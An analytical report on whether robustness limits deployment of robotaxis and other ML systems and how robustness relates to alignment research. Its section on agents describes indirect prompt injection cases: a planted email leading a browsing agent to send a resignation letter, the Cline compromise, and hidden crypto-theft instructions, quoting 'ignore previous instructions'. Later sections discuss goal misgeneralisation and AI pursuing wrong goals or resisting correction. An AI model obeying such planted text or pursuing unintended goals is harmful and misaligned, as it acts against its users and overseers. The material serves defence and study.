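A detailed map helps when the camera misses a permanent sign but not when it misses a temporary one, and an old map can mislead the car. Mapping also takes time. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo expands by first having human drivers map the streets and then running tests with specialists. The company plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

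If the software is unsure, the car can slow down or stop. This works only if the software can tell that it is unsure, which is why NIST chose to work on estimating uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from chance, such as noise in the sensor data, and some from what the model hasn't learned, such as how a vandalised sign looks. NIST describes three ways to estimate it:

- The detector can give a spread for the position of each box it draws, as well as a best guess.
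- The software can run one network about 50 times with random parts switched off and see how much the answers vary.
- The software can compare around 200 networks that started from different random values.

Running 50 or 200 passes on every frame is hard in the time a car has. More computing also wouldn't help when the detector misses an object entirely, as it missed a person in a manhole in an example from NIST, because without a box there is no uncertainty estimate to check. Attacks often transfer between similar networks, so a sticker that fools one might also lead most of the 200 to the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like confidence.

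Even when stopping is the right decision, a stopped car can block the road. In summer 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

A stopped robotaxi can get help from a remote worker. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles. That is about 73 an hour, so if each took ten minutes, about a dozen workers on duty could handle the average load for the whole state. Peaks are much harder to staff. If a power cut stopped 1,200 cars at once and each needed two minutes of attention, clearing them all in ten minutes would take 240 workers.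 Remote workers also can't help with a mistake the car hasn't detected, and they make mistakes too, as the Austin school-bus case showed.

Operators can also keep the cars away from conditions they handle badly. This works for conditions a company can predict, like fog on a particular bridge, but not against an attacker, and the company loses the rides it would have sold there.

Finally, a software update can correct a fault in thousands of cars within days. But somebody has to discover the fault first, and the update can miss part of the problem or cause a new one. NIST similarly calls adversarial training in cars reactive, because developers don't know every dangerous road condition in advance and have to train the next model on accident data.

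### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Tesla's driverless service shows that cars that rely on cameras can carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. It's unclear whether they are as robust as Waymo's cars, because Tesla's service is newer and smaller, and the company hasn't published a comparable crash rate.

The case for cameras is partly about money. A Cybercab costs $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software, and a cheaper car makes a larger fleet affordable. Tesla could be selling the car at a loss, though, so the price doesn't show what it costs to build. Waymo has also found savings while keeping lidar. Its new vehicle, the Ojai, is cheaper to deploy than earlier ones and better equipped for extreme weather, according to the Los Angeles Times.

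Supporters of cameras also point out that people drive by sight and that road signs and markings are made to be seen. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* describes how Tesla trains its network on video of human driving. But human drivers also crash in glare and fog, and the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating happened in such conditions. Lidar and radar should help most there. They should also help against a projected image of a pedestrian, which a camera-based system might mistake for a real person but which returns no laser pulse from where the body should be.

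For many of the failures in this report, the choice of sensors makes little difference. Both designs need a camera to read a sign. Waymo's cars had lidar, radar and cameras when they drove between cones and past school buses, and adding another kind of sensor doesn't help when the planner misjudges the situation. Multi-sensor designs are probably more robust to bad light and unexpected obstacles, but that advantage is narrower than one would think from the public argument.

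Waymo and Tesla now both operate in Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, which makes a better comparison possible. If both published their crashes and mileage there by weather and time of day, outsiders could see how much worse each fleet does in glare or heavy rain.

### Testing the bottleneck claim

A bottleneck is a constraint whose removal would speed up deployment. Suppose that a service can grow only as fast as its tightest constraint allows:

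$$G = \min(g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_k)$$

Here $g_1$ might be the growth that the supply of cars allows, $g_2$ the growth that permits allow, and so on. If a company has cars for 30% more rides, permits for 50% more and passengers for 20% more, then easier permits would not add any rides this year. A weakness can therefore be dangerous without being a bottleneck. The tightest constraint can also differ between roads, so it makes more sense to ask what limits the cars in a particular place than what limits the industry.

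In late 2026, insufficient natural robustness is keeping Waymo's robotaxis off freeways. Waymo updated its cars after the construction-zone recall, and freeway service began returning at the end of July. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. To resume them in California, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California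 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Better robustness would reopen those roads, so it meets the definition of a bottleneck.

The summer pause gives a rough idea of how much the freeways are worth. Hubbard's figures for California are:

| Period in 2026 | Waymo on freeways | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| April peak | Yes | 330,400 |
| June | No | about 315,000 |
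| July and August average | Returning from the end of July | about 288,000 |
| September | Returning gradually | about 357,000 |

Waymo's average rides in July and August were 13% below the April peak. If the pause in freeway service caused the whole drop, freeway service would have added about 15% to summer rides. That estimate is probably too high, because demand may fall in summer anyway. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the dip the pause caused. The pause probably reduced Waymo's rides, but most of them continued.

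Waymo kept expanding elsewhere. Only five of its 13 operating areas had freeway service before the ban, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 14 October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). One of its cars had driven into floodwater in San Antonio in April. On 27 October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week.

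Adversarial robustness fails the same test, because it is hard to name a city, road or hour that would open to robotaxis if someone invented a network that no sticker could fool. The DMV's stated conditions for lifting the freeway ban concern construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, not attacks. A company might be privately holding back because of a weakness it has found, but nothing in the public record suggests this.

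### What else slows the cars down

Cost limits some companies. Pony.ai lost $106 million in the third quarter on revenue of about $45 million, or $49 million after accounting adjustments. Frank McCleary, a consultant at Arthur D. Little quoted by The Straits Times, expects every robotaxi company to face the cost of training models and buying vehicles. Cheaper cars would speed deployment, at least for companies that depend on investors to fund expansion into each new city.

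Permits limit Zoox more than Waymo. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel, so it could not charge fares until NHTSA granted an exemption in summer 2026. The exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The rules were written for cars with drivers, so a more robust network wouldn't have removed this obstacle. In California, Waymo has permission to serve a larger area than it does now. The area it reports on to the state grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 after an approval in August, but the company said it would expand gradually. Los Angeles airport is closed to Waymo, and a representative of the airports agency said last year that the company would have to wait for a long-delayed passenger train.

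A shortage of cars doesn't seem to be limiting Waymo's service in California. Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no passenger aboard. It drove about 8.2 miles per ride, with the passenger in the car for 4.25 of them. If a shortage of cars had been the limit, the extra driving should have carried more people. Some of the empty cars may have been preparing for new areas or in the wrong places while the freeways were closed. Fewer empty miles would make each ride cheaper, which could speed growth.

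The load on remote staff also looks manageable on an ordinary day. Liability is harder to judge. Waymo's low rate of injury claims suggests liability isn't a large burden now, but a single fault that caused many crashes at once could change that.

Robotaxis give half a million rides a week, so plenty of people are willing to use them. Objections tend to come from people outside the cars. Some San Diego officials have asked the state for more say over where robotaxis operate, and drivers there complain that Waymos occupy public chargers. Such objections can slow expansion even if the cars drive well.

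Robustness partly overlaps with these other obstacles, however. Some of the cost of a Waymo pays for sensors that compensate for one another, and mapping and testing a city partly compensates for software that might not cope without it. McCleary says that how fast a company can launch depends on how well its technology can "adapt and understand and learn" a new environment, which is close to a definition of natural robustness. A network that handled any street and any weather would make a new city quicker and cheaper to open, even though no regulator had listed robustness as the obstacle. The saving would be limited, because a car would still need a backup for a camera that breaks.

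### Have attackers had a reason to try?

The evidence fits a weaker claim than the one from 2017. Fragility limits where and when robotaxis run, but it doesn't keep them off the road. Regulators have helped make this possible. In April 2026, California adopted rules that let the DMV impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In 2023, the state had suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether.

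Someone who still believes the 2017 claim could reply that nobody has yet had a reason to attack the cars' perception. The motive the article named may now be appearing. Ride-hail drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). This doesn't prove that Waymo is responsible, but angry drivers might act without proof.

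Some people have had a reason to attack robotaxis, and were angry enough to put cones on them and set them on fire. They didn't need adversarial examples to do it. A crafted sticker takes expertise and may not work on an unfamiliar model, while a cone costs a few dollars and works almost every time. So the absence of known sticker attacks reflects the cheaper, easier alternatives more than how well the cars would resist.

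A sticker makes sense only for somebody who wants what a cone can't deliver, such as a car that drives into danger when the attacker is miles away. Suppose that a pattern costs $c$ to design, fools a passing car with probability $p$ and is worth $b$ to the attacker each time it works. It pays once the number of cars that pass it, $N$, satisfies

$$N > \frac{c}{p\,b}$$

Waymo's weekly rides have grown tenfold since May 2024. Each additional car running the same software gives attackers another chance to use the same adversarial pattern, which takes no more work to design for a large fleet than for a small one. Attacks that weren't worth the trouble in 2024 could therefore become worthwhile even if they don't improve.

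The freeway ban also suggests that a few incidents might be enough to make adversarial robustness a bottleneck. The DMV acted after four cars made mistakes on two days, following similar incidents in May, and Waymo says the construction-zone cases caused no collisions or injuries. If a published adversarial pattern made several robotaxis run stop signs, a regulator could respond just as quickly. That restriction would do far more damage than the freeway ban, because a city service can't avoid stop signs, while a company that gives up freeways can keep most of its rides.

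Waymo could pull its cars from the affected junctions while it prepared an update. But the June update failed within months, even though road crews weren't rearranging their cones to defeat it. An attacker would study the next update and try again.

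## In which other systems does robustness limit deployment?

Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud checks face attackers who study every update and try again, because each success can earn money. Companies still use these systems widely because most single mistakes do little harm and other safeguards catch some of them. AI agents that read web pages are harder to deploy safely, and their developers openly limit what the agents may do on their own.

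### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for criminals who use gradients, the calculation behind most attacks in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check.

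Most of those pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In 100 that did look like attempts to evade the detector, the phishers had used decades-old tricks such as cropping or masking parts of the page or stretching a logo. The company kept the detector running and paid experts to handle the pages it couldn't.

This sample can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, because it includes only pages the detector was uncertain about. The detector would probably have misclassified a well-optimised page with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in the slides for their talk, acknowledging this limitation.

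Later work supports this conclusion. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence" of documented cases in which malicious actors caused harm with gradient-based examples. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that detect network intrusions, where an outsider can't see the model's parameters or query it. All three papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues, so they are only partly independent.

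None of this makes the models safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients can make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. Having gradients mainly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs.

Even that saving may matter little to a criminal. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The third-placed team needed 608 queries to the winners' 320, but it submitted first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking machine learning and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted people's time.

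### Why filters can live with mistakes

Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The early layers block large-scale attacks, such as floods of trial messages. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system also delays its response, which makes it hard for spammers to tell what triggered it. A self-driving car can't use this defence, because it has to respond to a stop sign within seconds and anyone at the kerb can watch.

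Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out when a robust model is worth having. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than others. The two models then cost the same when

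$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm that robustness prevents from attacks, and the right side is the harm from the extra ordinary mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = pA$. A model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs can therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before robustness does more harm than good.

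In Bunzel's comparison, current robust networks scored 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same design. For a model that starts at 90% accuracy, that loss is worthwhile only if more than 9% of inputs are attacks. But if a successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary mistake, one attack in about 10,000 inputs is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't return it. Their advice that most companies don't need robust models is therefore weakest where a single error is very expensive. This calculation also leaves out the cost of training, which they say can rise a hundredfold or more.

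Raff and colleagues count malware detection among the exceptions, because anyone can buy antivirus software and study it privately. Researchers worked out what content the Cylance detector associated with trusted programs, then added some of it to malicious files so that the detector classified them as harmless. They reported this to Cylance, and no criminal is confirmed to have profited from it. The company's fix reportedly included robust machine learning, which Raff and colleagues consider one of the few workable defences against such attacks.

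A similar attack on Proofpoint's spam filter needed no such fix. Researchers used information the filter left in emails to build a copy of it, then found messages that got past both. Other parts of Proofpoint's system, which the researchers hadn't attacked, could still block those messages.

### Faces and drones

Fraudsters gained much more by attacking a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices for payment. According to Raff and colleagues, the attackers stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software so that they seemed to respond like a live person, and collected $77 million. A network that resisted tiny pixel changes wouldn't have stopped them, because the fake video showed the right face. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key to sign invoices, so that the system would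 rely much less on face recognition. They don't report what the tax office changed.

Military drones face the most determined attackers. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links and satellite navigation that drones depend on. Operators accept heavy losses because many of the drones are cheap, and some now fly drones connected by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Jamming targets the signal rather than the neural network. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider defences against false GPS signals relatively mature, but say that relying on computer vision brings new weaknesses. Drones that navigate by camera when they lose the signal would give an enemy a reason to attack the vision model too.

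### Agents that read hostile text

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions for its user, such as browsing websites or sending email. The model receives its instructions and the text of a web page together, as ordinary language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) explains that many such programs cannot reliably separate the two. In an indirect prompt injection, someone uses this weakness to try to give an agent orders by putting text where the agent will read it.

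Developers don't expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack the company's own browsing agent. The attacking model proposed a text to plant, received a simulation of how the agent would respond, and revised the text. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly writes that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers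 are vulnerable (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI released the agent anyway but limited its autonomy. The agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI also advises users to keep it logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it narrow tasks. The Decoder argues that the weakness makes it hard to justify using agents at all for banking or confidential documents.

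Adversarial robustness is closer to being a bottleneck for AI agents than for robotaxis. If attackers could no longer manipulate agents with planted text, developers could let agents do more without asking the user. Some confirmations would remain, because an agent can buy the wrong thing even when no one is attacking it.

The attack on Cline, a coding assistant, shows what can happen when an agent has too much authority. Khan's *Clinejection* describes how Cline's maintainers added an AI agent in December 2025 to sort problem reports, which anyone with a free account could submit, and gave it broad privileges. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown attacker reportedly used planted instructions as one step towards obtaining the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish a release that also installed a separate program,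 OpenClaw. The release was downloaded an estimated 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

It isn't clear what the attacker gained. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that the attack had exposed user data. The company withdrew the release and revoked the credential the same day. It also changed how it publishes software and removed the agent that sorted reports, but the coding assistant is still available.

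### How common are these attacks?

Planted instructions are still rare on the open web, and most are crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found them on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instances. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, and 99% directly told the model to disregard its task. Many came from website owners who wanted to detect AI systems or keep them from using their content.

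In 5,200 trials, 13 models obeyed instructions embedded in a page at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. This fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model recognise, for instance, that an instruction is in a hidden comment. However, the search looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and would have missed attacks in new wording, so the 99% figure partly reflects the choice of phrases.

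Google also searched for known attacks and found mostly pranks and experiments, according to findings quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Since then, the financial motive has become clearer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. In October 2026, another security company said it had found a planted instruction file on a customer's machine and stopped it before it did meaningful damage. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running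 dangerous malware* reports that the company then reproduced the attack on coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same month, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the company recommended human approval for payments. Barracuda did not say how widespread the emails were. These companies sell protection, so they have a reason to emphasise the threat.

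Attackers can use trial and error more easily against AI agents than against a car's sign-recognition system, because they can write each new attempt in plain English.

### What decides whether fragility blocks deployment

Four things explain most of the differences between these systems: what an attacker gains, what one error costs, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a person can step in first. A rough condition combines them. Let $v$ be the value of using the system once, $a$ the chance that someone attacks that use, $s$ the chance that the attack succeeds, $u$ the chance that nobody then prevents or reverses the harm, and $L$ the loss. Deployment is worthwhile while

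$$v > a\,s\,u\,L$$

A larger gain for attackers raises $a$. Reversible errors and human checks lower $u$.

An agent might save its user a dollar's worth of time per task but lose $5,000 if it obeyed a planted instruction. Suppose it reads one page per task and obeys 8% of planted instructions, and nobody catches the mistake. If one page in 124,000 contains a planted instruction, the expected loss per task is about a third of a cent. If criminals raised that to one page in 100, the expected loss would be $4 and the agent would no longer be worth using. A confirmation step that stopped 90% of the bad payments would cut the expected loss to 40 cents, making the agent worth using again but less autonomous.

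The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the cases above and on the record of robotaxis.

| System | Attacker's gain | Cost of one error | Reversible? | Can a person step in? | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing filters | Small each time, but steady | Usually low | Often | Yes, for uncertain cases | Continues, with some losses |
| Malware detectors | High | Low to very high | Sometimes | Sometimes | Continues, with fixes |
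| Face checks for payments | High | High | Sometimes | Yes, if the operator allows time | Safer with a further check |
| Military drones | Very high | Often one cheap aircraft | No | Only while the link works | Continues, with heavy losses |
| AI agents with account access | Potentially high | Low to very high | Depends on the action | Yes, at the cost of autonomy | Restricted |
| Robotaxis | Low so far | Up to several deaths | No, after a crash | Rarely in time | Continues, with little protection if motives change |

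Driving does badly on three of the four scales. A collision can kill, and it can't be reversed the way a bank might recall a payment. No one is likely to step in before a robotaxi runs a stop sign, though a driver-assistance system does better here if the driver is watching the road. The harm is often small when a fake sign makes a car stop for no reason, because the car can usually just drive on.

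Robotaxis stay out of trouble because attackers gain little from targeting them, and operators have little control over that. A phishing filter can remain useful under constant attack because its mistakes do little harm and experts can review the doubtful cases. A robotaxi company would have neither protection if attacks on its cars became profitable. Raff and colleagues also warn that as companies fix their ordinary security weaknesses, attacks on the models themselves eventually become the easiest option.

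## Why is this work usually kept apart from alignment research?

Alignment research asks how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Many alignment researchers worry about future systems far more capable than today's, which might pursue a goal nobody wanted and resist correction. A car that misreads a stop sign seems to have a different problem, because it has the right goal but makes a mistake. Much of the separation comes from that intuition, and the rest comes from practical judgements about where an extra researcher or dollar would do the most good.

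### What a system is trying to do

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the intuition its best-known form in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such a system to a human assistant who buys apples because they think H likes them. The assistant is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning more about H would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned, because alignment concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

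By this definition, a car that misreads a sign is incompetent, not misaligned. Christiano accepts that others define alignment more broadly and that a broader definition would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

He also calls his definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something. The idea of trying fits a whole car that chooses among routes and manoeuvres better than it fits a detector that draws boxes around signs.

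### Two cars that hit a pedestrian

Suppose that two cars each hit a pedestrian, one because it didn't detect her and the other because its training rewarded only speed. Let $p$ be the car's estimate of the chance that someone is in its path, $C$ the cost its objective assigns to a collision, and $D$ the cost of the delay if it brakes. The car brakes if

$$p\,C > D$$

If we assign, for illustration, a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 5 to the delay from braking, a well-designed car should brake whenever it estimates more than a one in 2,000 chance that a pedestrian is in its path.

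| | Car that misses her | Car trained only for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a pedestrian, $p$ | 0.01% | 99% |
| Cost of a collision in its objective, $C$ | 10,000 | 0 |
| Expected cost of driving on | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of braking | 5 | 5 |
| What it does | Drives on | Drives on |
| With perfect perception | Brakes | Drives on |
| With a corrected objective | Drives on | Brakes |

The two crashes look the same to a bystander but need different fixes, since better perception would prevent only the first. An attacker with a sticker or a patterned T-shirt causes the first kind of crash, by lowering $p$ without changing the objective.

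The second car is misaligned only if the trained system's sole goal is speed. Christiano warns against assuming that a system's motive is the same as the objective that shaped it, and points out that evolution optimised humans for reproduction without making reproduction their motive. If collisions delayed the car a lot in training, it might have learned to brake for pedestrians anyway.

Real cases are also harder to sort than the table suggests. The Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio might belong with either car, because the public filing doesn't include enough information to determine the cause. If its objective gave too little weight to the danger, its fault was a milder form of the second car's.

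### Schemes that cover both

Several influential schemes treat both faults as AI safety problems but classify them separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may specify the wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check the system's behaviour against it often enough. Or the objective may be right, but the system may learn badly from poor or insufficient data.

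"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, its objective is wrong. If it applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous, it has a problem with distribution shift. The paper is about accidents, so it leaves deliberate attacks to security research.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned this into a sharper test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They built small grid-based games in which an agent learns from a visible reward $R$, while a hidden function $R^*$ scores how well it does what the designers want. A game poses a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical but the agent still does badly. In one game, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. The hidden score also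 deducts up to 10 points for leaving a box where it can't be pushed back. An agent that maximizes the visible reward takes the shortest route to the goal, which traps the box.

Leike and colleagues classed adversaries and distribution shift as robustness problems. They chose all their games with very powerful future agents in mind, so they saw robustness as more than a short-term concern.

In 2018, DeepMind's Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category, assurance, which covers understanding a system and keeping control of it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains their scheme with a robot vacuum cleaner:

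- **Specification.** The robot earns reward for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt again and again.
- **Robustness.** It meets a vase, which its training data didn't include, and breaks it because it has not learned that vases are fragile.
- **Assurance.** Its owners can't tell why it behaves as it does, or can't easily switch it off.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories.

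*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which deals with the institutions and computer systems around a model. Its example of a robustness problem is a car that has to stop for a tilted or half-hidden stop sign, but not for one on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. It uses "alignment" to mean building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. A later survey, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), goes further by discussing robustness, monitoring and systemic safety together and making alignment a separate hard problem.

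None of these schemes uses the two cars as examples, but their definitions imply the following answers.

| Scheme | Car that misses the pedestrian | Car trained only for speed | Sticker on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Competence | Alignment | Competence |
| Amodei and colleagues | Distribution shift | Wrong objective | Security, outside the scheme |
| Leike and colleagues | Robustness | Specification | Robustness |
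| DeepMind in 2018 | Robustness | Specification | Robustness |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness | Alignment | Robustness |

Every scheme separates the two cars, but in most of them the separation is a division of labour within one field. Hendrycks and colleagues write that safety requires progress on all four of their problems.

### Keeping the skill but losing the goal

Some failures concern both robustness and alignment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

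The reward was correct throughout, so this is a robustness problem by Leike and colleagues' test. But the agent had learned to move right rather than find the coin, so in Christiano's terms it was trying to do the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal. They call it a capability failure when the system loses those abilities.

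Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour $\tau$ must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability that a system that pursues a reward would behave that way, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the probability that a system that just follows a rule would behave that way.

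In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and collected repeated penalties. Standing still would usually have scored about zero, so in this case the agent's competence made the result worse.

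Langosco and colleagues take this as a reason to worry more about wrong goals. A capable system with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while a capability failure risks only accidents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedies can backfire. A better model of the world normally makes a system more competent, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more competently. The car trained only for speed could use sharper perception to pass closer to pedestrians without slowing down. This is the best theoretical argument for treating the problems separately, because progress on robustness doesn't guarantee progress on alignment and could make a misaligned system more dangerous.

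The distinction is much less clear for the neural networks that read signs. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals are hard to tell apart in ordinary supervised learning, and they use adversarial examples to illustrate this. A network that relies on a faint texture that predicts the label could be described as failing to learn what a stop sign is, or as competently learning the wrong thing.

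Shah, Varma and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new conditions, which they provisionally define as being easy to tune for it. The Waymos that drove between the cones met this condition if a little extra training would have kept them out of the closed lane. Their behaviour would then count as goal misgeneralisation if some other goal explained it, such as staying clear of other freeway hazards. If they needed extensive retraining, it would be a capability failure. But the definition doesn't specify how much retraining is too much, so two engineers could classify the same incident differently.

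The same remedy can also reduce both failures. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Similarly, more varied pictures can stop a sign reader from relying on orange cones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that set intermediate targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates reduce both failures because they require the agent to understand its own abilities and help it reject bad targets.

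Even the terminology has shifted between robustness and alignment. An earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' paper called goal misgeneralisation an "objective robustness failure". Hendrycks and colleagues discuss "competent errors" under robustness, giving the example of a digital assistant that can book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

### Why alignment researchers put their effort elsewhere

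The definitions explain why someone might sort the problems into two groups, but alignment researchers leave robustness to other people for several practical reasons.

One reason is that each failure does limited harm. The clearest recent statement of this view is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider only harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. They expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, which they say are already extremely unlikely to cause severe harm. They acknowledge that this is partly because their threshold for severe harm is so high. A robotaxi crash that killed several people would fall far below it. Their reasoning is sound for a single car's error, but weaker for an error that a whole fleet shares.

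Another reason is that companies already have to pay for robustness if they want to sell a working product. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind holds a version of this view, according to the introduction to his interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Nobody leaves a bridge's safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers", because it is central to the whole design. Similarly, DeepMind (2019) describes robustness failures as a kind of bug, meaning behaviour that doesn't match what the system is supposed to do. The incentive is strong for Waymo, which can't return to California's freeways until it shows that its cars handle construction zones. A charity that funded the same work would probably change little.

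Hendrycks and colleagues accept only part of this. They agree that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but say companies lack incentives to prepare them for events outside past experience. They also cite the 737 MAX. Boeing rushed its design to keep pace with a competitor, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

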